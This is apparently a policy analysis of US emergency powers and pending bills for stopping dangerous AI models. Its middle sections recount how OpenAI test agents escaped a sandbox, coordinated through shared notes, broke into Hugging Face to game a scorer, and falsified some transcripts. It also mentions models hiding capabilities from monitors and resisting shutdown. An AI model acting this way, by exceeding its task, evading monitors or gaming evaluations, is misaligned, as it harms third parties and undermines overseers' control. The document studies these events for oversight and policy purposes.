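The *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* of 1977 is the usual legal basis for American sanctions. The President must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He can then block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He could use this power to stop an American company from selling a dangerous model to a foreign army. The act is poorly suited to a model that escapes its developer's control in California, because that threat comes from inside the country.

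The Act also forbids the President to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials". Two federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. An AI company would argue that the exception also covers a model's answers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, so a President who tried to extend it to a domestic shutdown could expect close scrutiny.

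The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to collect reports from AI developers, is mainly a law for getting things made. The President can make a company fill defence orders before its other orders and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A government lawyer might argue that the President could allocate a data centre's computing power to defence work, leaving a dangerous model without the computing power to run. But before the President can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defence. He would struggle to show that a model is scarce if the problem is that too many people can use it.

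In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Act for the opposite purpose, to compel the company to supply its Claude models without restrictions on military use, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the President his bluntest emergency power. After proclaiming a war or a threat of war, he can close "any facility or station for wire communication" or put it under government control. His power over radio stations also applies in other national emergencies. Congress wrote the law for telephone exchanges and broadcasters, and it is unclear whether a data centre is a communication facility. The power more plausibly covers the network links to the data centre, but closing them would also take offline any hospital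 or shop website hosted there, and the model could keep running inside the building.

### The "internet kill switch" of 2010

In June 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman (I-CT), Susan Collins (R-ME) and Tom Carper (D-DE) introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act to create a more precise power for cyberattacks. It would have let the President declare a cyber emergency when an attack on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, was under way or imminent. A new centre in the Department of Homeland Security could then have ordered the operators to take emergency measures.

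The measures had to be the least disruptive feasible, and they expired after 30 days unless the government renewed them. After critics objected, the senators' committee added a requirement that Congress approve any extension beyond 120 days. Operators could propose their own measures if they were equally effective, and operators that obeyed an order had some protection from lawsuits.

Opponents called the bill an "internet kill switch" anyway. Lieberman reinforced the label when he told CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and "we need to have that here too". The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the President a cruder version of the power. Civil liberties groups worried that the bill did not say clearly enough which measures the government could order, and so might still let the government cut people off from the internet.

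The bill never got a Senate floor vote and lapsed at the end of the year. In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests, which made any such power look worse. In February the three senators introduced a new version, the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act, which expressly denied the President authority to shut down the internet. It also failed, and the cybersecurity bill that Lieberman and Collins introduced in the Senate in 2012 left out the emergency power.

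The comparison is partly unfair to H.R. 9917, because closing a network silences everyone who uses it, while stopping one model leaves its users free to say the same things elsewhere. But H.R. 9917 lacks the 2010 bill's expiry date and its requirement to use the least disruptive measure. Lieberman and his colleagues also rejected the label "kill switch", which Lieu and Moran put in their bill's title.

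### Grounded aircraft and closed reactors

Federal agencies have stopped dangerous machines on short notice for decades. The head of the FAA can issue an order without warning if he or she believes an emergency threatens air safety. The agency must then immediately begin a formal proceeding, and an airline or manufacturer has 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The 2019 order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX had no end date, but it did not stop Boeing from building more of the aircraft. Similarly, H.R. 9917 might not stop a developer from training its next model.

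When the FAA issues an emergency order suspending an airline's certificate, the independent National Transportation Safety Board quickly reviews whether an emergency exists and must decide the full appeal within 60 days.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend a reactor's licence immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if a violation was wilful, but it must explain why the order cannot wait. The operator can ask for a hearing and, before the hearing, argue that the immediate suspension rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". In March 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant did not restart until 1989.

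**Emergency orders under existing law**

| Order | Trigger | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft grounding | Emergency affecting air safety | No fixed limit | FAA proceeding; federal appeals court |
| Suspension of an airline's certificate | Emergency affecting air safety | No fixed limit, but final ruling on appeal within 60 days | Independent safety board, then federal appeals court |
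| Suspension of a reactor's licence | Public health, safety or interest, or a wilful violation | No fixed limit | Hearing within the commission, then federal appeals court |
| Export letter of June 2026 | Unacceptable risk of foreign military-intelligence use | Until a later letter changes it | Licence application to the same department |

These regimes show that an open-ended order can be workable if someone outside the official's chain of command can review it quickly. They also require aircraft makers and reactor operators to have a licence from the start, so inspectors already know the equipment when something goes wrong. H.R. 9917 would not create that advantage. The Peach Bottom order was also easy to understand, because the plant needed staff who stayed awake. Under H.R. 9917, a Homeland Security official might order changes to a model that the department had never examined, and nobody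 may know how to prove that a repaired model is safe.

### A hearing before or after the order

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a chance to respond beforehand. Emergencies are an exception. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt dangerous mining immediately. The law defined the danger that justified a halt and required an answer within five days when a mine owner asked for temporary relief.

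H.R. 9917 has the same five-day limit, so a court would probably accept its basic design when a model is doing serious damage. The bill is harder to defend when nothing is urgent. The government could issue an order weeks after a model hid one minor action from a monitor, and it would struggle to explain why it could not have heard from the company first.

Two courts considered this question in 2026 in a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk.

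In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no warning. The Pentagon's only written analysis was a memo by Emil Michael, the defence official whom the White House later asked to design its incident reporting process. Michael claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The court said Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if officials had asked.

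A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, on a similar designation under a different statute. It held that a hearing after the designation was enough because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

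Both courts accepted that a real emergency can justify acting first, but they disagreed about whether there was one. The appeals court's view matters more for H.R. 9917 because companies would bring their challenges there.

The California case is nevertheless a strong practical argument for even a short notice period. Officials can misunderstand how a model works, and the developer's staff are best able to correct them. Congress could require the Secretary to send the company the unclassified evidence and wait 24 hours for a reply, unless the delay would risk serious harm. When there is no time for this, Congress could require a hearing before an independent judge within a few days of the order.

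### Free speech

A company could raise the same free-speech objection to a shutdown order as to a licence, and the government's best answer would again be that it is stopping dangerous conduct. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that New York could close a bookshop over prostitution on the premises without violating the First Amendment. The Court went further in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it upheld a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. It found the danger that China would collect Americans' data sufficient to justify the law, without relying on the views people expressed on TikTok.

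The argument fails if officials act because of what the model outputs or what its developer says. The California judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo cited the company's hostility in the press as a reason for distrust. The appeals court in Washington found instead that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, since it had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of similar advocacy.

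A statute could expressly forbid orders based on lawful speech, but a company would still have to prove that its speech motivated the order. Anthropic had the President's own posts as evidence, but a more discreet official would leave much less. Requiring every order to describe a specific dangerous event would therefore probably protect companies better than forbidding that motive.

### Who pays for a mistaken order?

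The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Companies have usually lost claims for compensation when the government stopped an activity without taking it over. During the Second World War, federal officials closed gold mines so that the miners would move to more useful work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the owners were owed no compensation because the government had never taken possession of the mines. A developer that keeps its weights and can restart its model later would have an even weaker claim. The result could be different if the government ran the model itself.

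The losses could still be large. If a company has $65 billion in annual revenue and a quarter of that comes from one model, an 18-day suspension of the model would cost it about $800 million, even if the order turned out to be a mistake. Its customers would lose money too, and the letter that ended Anthropic's suspension did nothing for them, as Spencer Fane points out.

Congress could compensate a company when a court finds an order unjustified. This would discourage careless orders, but it might also make officials hesitate when a model is dangerous. Limiting compensation to orders that had no reasonable basis would reduce that problem.

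### Political misuse

The Pentagon dispute suggests that judges will not reliably narrow a broad emergency law. The statute in the California case covered the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge held that Anthropic was not an adversary. In the Washington case, where the statute covered the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product, the majority decided that training Claude to refuse some tasks counted as manipulation, though it had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label as a supply chain risk any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

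The same court might read H.R. 9917's definition of loss of control just as literally, so Congress would have to write any limit into the bill's text.

Judicial review may also come too late. The appeals court expedited Anthropic's case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but ruled almost seven months after the Pentagon's formal decision. A company facing that wait would have good reason to accept whatever terms officials offered. An expiry date helps because the government has to justify the order again to extend it, even if no court has ruled.

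Officials can also use an emergency power without issuing an order. Reviews under Trump's June executive order are voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. The government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, and it did. Altman did not object to thorough testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Requiring officials to report such requests to Congress would at least make them visible.

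A new shutdown law would leave existing powers in place unless Congress said otherwise. If the law required notice, reasons and a deadline, an official might well choose to send an export letter instead, which requires none of these. The FRONTIER Act would prevent this for imminent catastrophic risks by making its own procedure the only one. Without a similar clause, officials could avoid a shutdown law's safeguards by using an older power.

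## The same cases under each approach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best documented case of AI agents attacking an outside company. It is also a hard case for most of the bills, because it began during a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and a research model of similar size that the company had trained to be unusually persistent. Copies of both worked as agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents could still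 fetch software packages through an internal server running Artifactory.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the notes and added their own. By 26 May some were using the Artifactory server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed. A month later agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop.

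The agents eventually overloaded the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it had found and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their tasks worked. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models, and OpenAI let two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research examine the records. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. These agents looked for ways to fool the scorer. Within hours they worked out how to generate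 the flags without hacking the targets, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them.

Earlier accounts, including one in Fortune (2026), said the models were looking for the answers to the test. METR's explanation is better supported, because its team had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. But the transcripts were so long that the team relied heavily on AI tools to read them, and it warns that those tools made mistakes.

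On 10 July an agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. The next day agents uploaded a file that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal its passwords, then began running commands on the company's systems. They had administrator access to several clusters less than 13 hours after taking over the first machine. By 13 July they had copied four private code repositories. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

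**The breach, its discovery and its disclosure, 2026**

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and let it continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over Artifactory and takes the server offline |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
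| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face realise that they are investigating the same attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work using the research model's family |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |

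OpenAI took nine days after the break-in began to connect it with its own agents. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several of them.

### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have applied?

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether H.R. 9917 would have applied to the breach. There is reason to doubt that it would have.

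A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents broke into Hugging Face while still working on ExploitGym, so OpenAI could argue that everything they did was part of a structured test. A second problem is that the technology must be something a company offers to third parties. About 95% of the agents involved used the research model, which OpenAI had never offered to anyone.

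The contrary reading relies on the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, which defines red-teaming as requiring "a controlled environment". OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's production servers, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. On this reading, a test can start within the exclusion but fall outside it when the agents escape. The bill does not define "other structured testing", but a court could reasonably expect it to resemble red-teaming and therefore to require a controlled environment too. Otherwise a company could exempt almost any accident by calling the work a test.

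The sponsors' stated purpose supports this reading. They said the bill was meant to address the Hugging Face incident, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. A court would give that some weight, though less than it gives the statute's text.

The third-party test is a bigger obstacle to applying the bill. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack and was available to the public, but it went on sale only in 2026, and the bill counts revenue from the previous calendar year. Neither model was covered if each has to qualify separately, but Homeland Security could act on both if OpenAI qualifies as a company because of its older products. The case for using the bill against this breach depends on a court accepting that broader reading.

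The government would also have to show that the breach was one of the bill's four kinds of incident. The breach did not kill anyone, and nobody has shown damage of $100 million. Loss of control fits best, because the agents pursued goals that OpenAI did not intend. Adam Thierer's argument that the system did what people directed it to do would help the company, but METR's evidence counts against it. The instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw, and agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

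Congress could settle the matter by limiting the testing exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment and covering models that a company uses only internally.

### Could any of the bills have prevented the breach?

A release licence would not have mattered, because OpenAI was not releasing the research model. A development licence could have helped if inspectors had checked the sandbox beforehand. They might have noticed that many agents shared Artifactory credentials, which let them leave notes for one another. S. 5616, the Romney bill, would set standards for red-teaming during training, and a good standard could require developers to keep agents apart.

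More mandatory testing could have made an accident like this more likely. To measure a model's full hacking ability, testers have to switch off protections that ordinary customers cannot remove. METR thinks the usual cyber safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. If the Energy Department ran similar tests under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it would need a more secure sandbox than OpenAI's.

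Reporting had the best chance of changing what happened, but only if the deadline ran from the June alert. Nathaniel Moran's reporting bill covers attempts to gain unauthorised access. It exempts behaviour that a test is designed to provoke, but ExploitGym was designed to provoke attacks on practice targets, and these agents were attacking OpenAI's own server. Under this bill, a report would have been due by 4 July, a week before the break-in. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have been due on 30 June if a court treated the event as loss of control. The Kill Switch Act's deadline would have been 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

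If the reporting period began only on 20 July, none of the three bills would have required a report before OpenAI's public announcement the next day.

An official who received a report in early July might not have done much with it, since nobody had yet attacked an outside company. But a legal deadline would have forced the on-call staff to tell lawyers and senior managers. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. Making someone explain its significance to them could have been more useful than anything the government would have done with the report.

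An emergency order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* reported that the company had detected and stopped the intrusion itself. But an order could have sped up the clean-up. OpenAI took until 23 July to shut down the work it knew about, and on 29 July it found and stopped another version of the research model.

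### A released model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose a company released a model three months ago, and an outside researcher now shows that it can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. Nobody has used it for that yet, as far as anyone knows.

A licensing agency might have caught this before release if its tests had checked for it. Otherwise, the agency would need the power to suspend the licence, which Altman's 2023 proposal included. The Energy Department could find the danger through its own tests, but could only write a report and recommend safeguards.

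Under Moran's bill, the company would have seven days to report the capability, but the researcher would not have to tell the government anything. In June 2026, another company, Amazon, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. A good reporting system would give outsiders like Amazon somewhere to send such a finding.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power fits this case well because its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons. The Commerce Secretary could order the company to block the dangerous answers while leaving the rest of the model running. An order could not take back answers users had already received, so investigators would also need the company's logs to find out who had asked for them.

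H.R. 9917 does much worse. Lieu said in October that a company must be able to turn a system off "if it's got capabilities you did not expect", according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Under his bill, though, an unexpected capability alone would not justify an order. Concealing a capability from a monitor counts as an incident, but if the model had hidden its knowledge of biology during a safety test, the testing exclusion would probably apply, even though the incentive to hide a capability is strongest during a test.

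### A dangerous model used only inside the company

The same weakness in OpenAI's systems led to a second incident. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind. They regained administrator access to Artifactory, took control of a cluster and read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Outsiders could easily have missed this incident, because without the attack on Hugging Face, no outside company would have had a reason to investigate.

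The government would therefore depend on the developer, or on an employee willing to come forward, for information. The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries of internal risks would help with problems that develop slowly. But a company that started using a model the day after sending one summary could use it for about three months before the next was due, though the licensed verifier might hear about it sooner.

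Only a licence that covers development would let officials refuse permission before the model existed. The Sanders-Casar bill would give them this power, but it would also make companies wait for approval of research that may be harmless. The Energy Department could demand access for testing only once it knew the model existed.

The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce suspend internal use or further training once officials knew of a catastrophic and imminent risk. Under H.R. 9917, Homeland Security could act only on the broad reading of the bill's coverage rules, and even then it might not be able to stop training.

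Internal models may also become harder to supervise as they do more of a company's research. "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing," said Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for every frontier developer, to AP. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, so officials would learn of this work earlier.

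### A model whose weights are already public

Suppose thousands of people have downloaded a model before anyone discovers that it is very good at attacking hospital networks. The developer can delete its own copy but cannot change the ones people have already downloaded.

Only prior permission could have prevented this. Under S. 5616, the government could have prohibited publication if it had reviewed the model in time and the evaluation had detected the danger. Mandatory testing might have persuaded a responsible developer to wait. After publication, a report would still let officials warn hospitals and help them fix the flaws that the model exploits. However, the developer would have little to report about attacks, since it cannot see what people do with their copies.

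In an interview posted by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu called open-weight models "a difficult problem" and said his bill as written would not affect them. An order to a large cloud host might still make misuse less convenient, but it would not stop a criminal who runs the model on private hardware or a host in another country.

Prohibiting the publication of powerful weights would also have drawbacks, because hospitals and small companies can use open models to look for flaws in their own software. After the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender", as quoted by Reason. His business depends on open models, but it was also the victim of the attack. The case for prohibiting publication is strongest when a capability helps attackers much more than defenders, which is easier to argue about making pathogens than about finding software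 flaws.

**How the four approaches compare**

| | Licensing | Mandatory testing | Reporting | Emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before release, or before training | Before release or during use | After the company notices a problem | While the danger continues |
| Information needed | Tests that predict how people will use the model | Access to the model and skilled testers | The company's logs and an honest account | Which model is responsible, who runs it and how serious the danger is |
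| Burden of proof | On the developer under a licence; on officials under a veto | On nobody, unless the law sets a pass mark | On officials, if they accuse a company of not reporting | On officials, though H.R. 9917 sets no standard of proof |
| Cost of a mistaken action | A useful model arrives late or never | Delay, and possible accidents or theft during tests | Staff time and false alarms | Lost revenue and disruption for users |
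| Cost of inaction | Under a veto, a dangerous model goes on sale; under a licence, a safe one waits | Nobody discovers the danger | Officials hear from a victim, or never | The harm continues and may be irreversible |

### When is stopping a model worth the cost?

An official deciding whether to stop a model can start with this rule: stop it if the expected harm averted, *p* × *a* × *H*, is greater than the cost of stopping, *C*. Here *p* is the chance that the harm will happen if nobody acts, *a* is the share of it that stopping the model would avert, and *H* is the size of the harm.

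A company with revenue of $65 billion a year takes in about $178 million a day. If a one-day shutdown would cost it all of that day's revenue and avert half of a $1 billion harm, the shutdown breaks even when the probability of the harm is about 36% ($178 million divided by $500 million). If the possible harm is $10 billion, the break-even probability falls to 3.6%.

The length of the shutdown matters just as much. At the same rate, Anthropic would lose $3.2 billion if all its revenue stopped for 18 days, which is how long Commerce restricted its models in June.

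**Break-even probability when a shutdown averts half the harm**

| Length of shutdown | Cost | Harm of $1 billion | Harm of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $178 million | 36% | 3.6% |
| 18 days | $3.2 billion | Never worthwhile | 64% |

These figures support a low standard of proof for a very short shutdown order and a higher one for each extension. Officials could stop a model for a day on limited evidence and use the time to investigate. An order with no expiry date, as in H.R. 9917, does not require them to reconsider as the cost rises.

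A milder measure can also be better than a shutdown that passes the test. Suppose the chance of a $1 billion harm is 40%. A one-day shutdown that averts half the harm has an expected benefit of $200 million and costs $178 million, for a net gain of $22 million. If blocking one capability would avert 40% of the harm and cost only $10 million, the net gain would be $150 million. Lieu complains that the June export order left "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". This example supports his complaint and is a reason to make the milder controls in his own bill compulsory.

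The rule counts the company's lost revenue but not its users' losses, which could be larger if a hospital or bank relied on the model. Revenue also overstates the company's own loss, partly because some customers will come back later. Officials would also have to put a monetary value on deaths. Irreversible harm, such as an epidemic, deserves extra weight because a company can restart a model after a mistaken shutdown order. A shutdown would avert a smaller share of the harm if the model resisted it or had already escaped to other computers, as Semafor warns models may.

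Most importantly, officials may have very little idea of *p*, the probability of harm. If they cannot tell whether the chance of a $10 billion harm is 2% or 20%, they cannot use the rule to decide whether to order a one-day shutdown.

### Why an order depends on reporting

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Nobody had yet connected the agent to OpenAI, so even under a perfect shutdown law, Homeland Security would not have known which company to order to stop the model. The two companies made the connection four days later, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records.

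The developer also has most of the evidence needed to estimate the danger. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and still could not rule out that it had missed relevant activity. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. An official with an emergency power would need those facts within hours.

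Voluntary cooperation has limits even when a company is helpful. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says the redactions did not hide anything important to its conclusions unless it noted otherwise. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions. A government investigator with a subpoena would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

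A reporting duty is less useful if the records behind it are inaccurate. METR estimates that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, by making one command look like another. These were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more capable model might hide its actions better.

Reports are also less useful if no one has the power to act on them. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to combine mandatory incident reporting with authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. But a company is less likely to report a problem promptly if it expects a shutdown order to follow. Congress could reduce that fear by giving companies that report quickly the first chance to fix the problem, unless waiting would be dangerous.

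Testing and licensing can also improve emergency decisions. When a report arrived, officials who had already tested the model would have some idea of what it could do, and inspectors who had already checked the developer's controls would know which ones were likely to work.

Acting often costs least before the government knows anything. Suppose stopping the ExploitGym run on 27 June would have cost OpenAI $1 million in wasted computing and delay, and would have prevented 90% of a possible $100 million harm. Stopping would have been worthwhile if the chance of that harm was above about 1.1%. Only OpenAI's staff could have made the decision that day.

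## What happened to the bills in Congress, and why

Neither chamber of Congress has passed a bill on the safety of frontier models. Three Senate bills from 2023 and 2024 got furthest. A committee approved them, but the full Senate never voted on them.

**How far the main bills got**

| Bill | Committee | Furthest stage | Last recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune-Klobuchar bill (S. 3312) | Senate Commerce | Approved by committee | Senate calendar, 18 Dec 2024; lapsed 3 Jan 2025 |
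| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Senate Commerce | Approved by committee | Senate calendar, 18 Dec 2024; lapsed 3 Jan 2025 |
| TEST AI Act (S. 3162) | Senate Commerce | Approved by committee | Senate calendar, 17 Dec 2024; lapsed 3 Jan 2025 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460) | House Education and Workforce | Introduced | Referral to committee, May 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | House Homeland Security | Introduced | Introduction, 23 July 2026; still in committee on 26 Nov |
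| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | House Energy and Commerce; House Science | Introduced | Referral to both committees, 23 July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy tried to bypass committee | Request for unanimous consent | Paul's objection, 16 Sept 2026 |

Romney and his colleagues introduced S. 5616 in December 2024, weeks before that Congress ended and Romney retired. No committee is known to have voted on the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, Moran's incident reporting bill or the Sanders-Casar ban.

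Congress has made more progress on narrower AI bills. Steptoe lists two bills to help small businesses use AI, which the House passed in January 2026, and a package on children's online safety, including rules for chatbots, which the House passed in June. None of these would let an official stop a company's main product.

### Forums, a roadmap and a late start

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted senators to learn about AI before they legislated. Between September and December 2023, he and three colleagues held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. Hawley objected that senators were taking private advice from companies they were supposed to regulate.

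The four senators published a roadmap in May 2024. They recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research but did not include a bill on frontier models. They asked the Senate's committees to work out when the government should require tests before release. By then the committees had less than eight months left to write and pass anything.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Thune-Klobuchar bill on 31 July 2024, 259 days after its introduction, but did not formally report it to the full Senate until 18 December, according to U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024). FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* lists the bill as number 723 on the Senate's calendar. It was placed there with 16 days left in that Congress, most of them over Christmas.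 The TEST AI Act, which would have expanded government facilities for testing AI, had reached the calendar a day earlier, according to The Lobby News' *TEST AI Act of 2024*.

S. 4178, the bill to make the government's testing institute permanent, ran out of time despite powerful support. Maria Cantwell, who wrote it, chaired the Commerce Committee. In October 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of other organisations urged Congress to make the institute permanent by the end of the year. The bill also would not have forced companies to do anything, so industry opposition is a poor explanation for its failure.

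### The fight over state laws

In the next Congress, the main argument was about whether states could keep their own AI rules. A valid federal law preempts, or overrides, any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also preempt all state regulation of a subject. States may add stricter rules if the federal rules are a "floor", but not if they are a "ceiling".

House Republicans first tried to preempt state AI laws without creating federal rules to replace them. In May 2025, they put a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws into Trump's main budget bill. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so Republicans did not need Democratic votes. But Republican senators Rand Paul, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn opposed the ban, according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025).

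The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That result overstates the opposition, because senators who had supported the ban, including Ted Cruz, its leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once they knew they had lost.

In November 2025, Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, hoped to add a new ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, according to *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (Common Dreams, 2025). *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that this attempt also failed.

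Trump then acted without Congress, issuing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order drew opposition from both parties. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, pointed out that "an executive order can't block states".

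He was right that the order could not repeal a state law, but the federal government can still pressure a state by suing it. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change, since Colorado's legislature had already delayed the law once.

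### What the states stood to lose

Three states have passed laws on frontier models, the main rules that preemption would affect. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois passed a bill shortly before the Great American AI Act draft came out, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

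The June 2026 draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. According to Trahan's office, the draft would have "federalized" the three frontier laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

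Unlike the earlier attempts at preemption, this draft offered federal rules in return, including outside audits and incident reports. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported it, while the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, criticised the preemption clause. Lieu and the other leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

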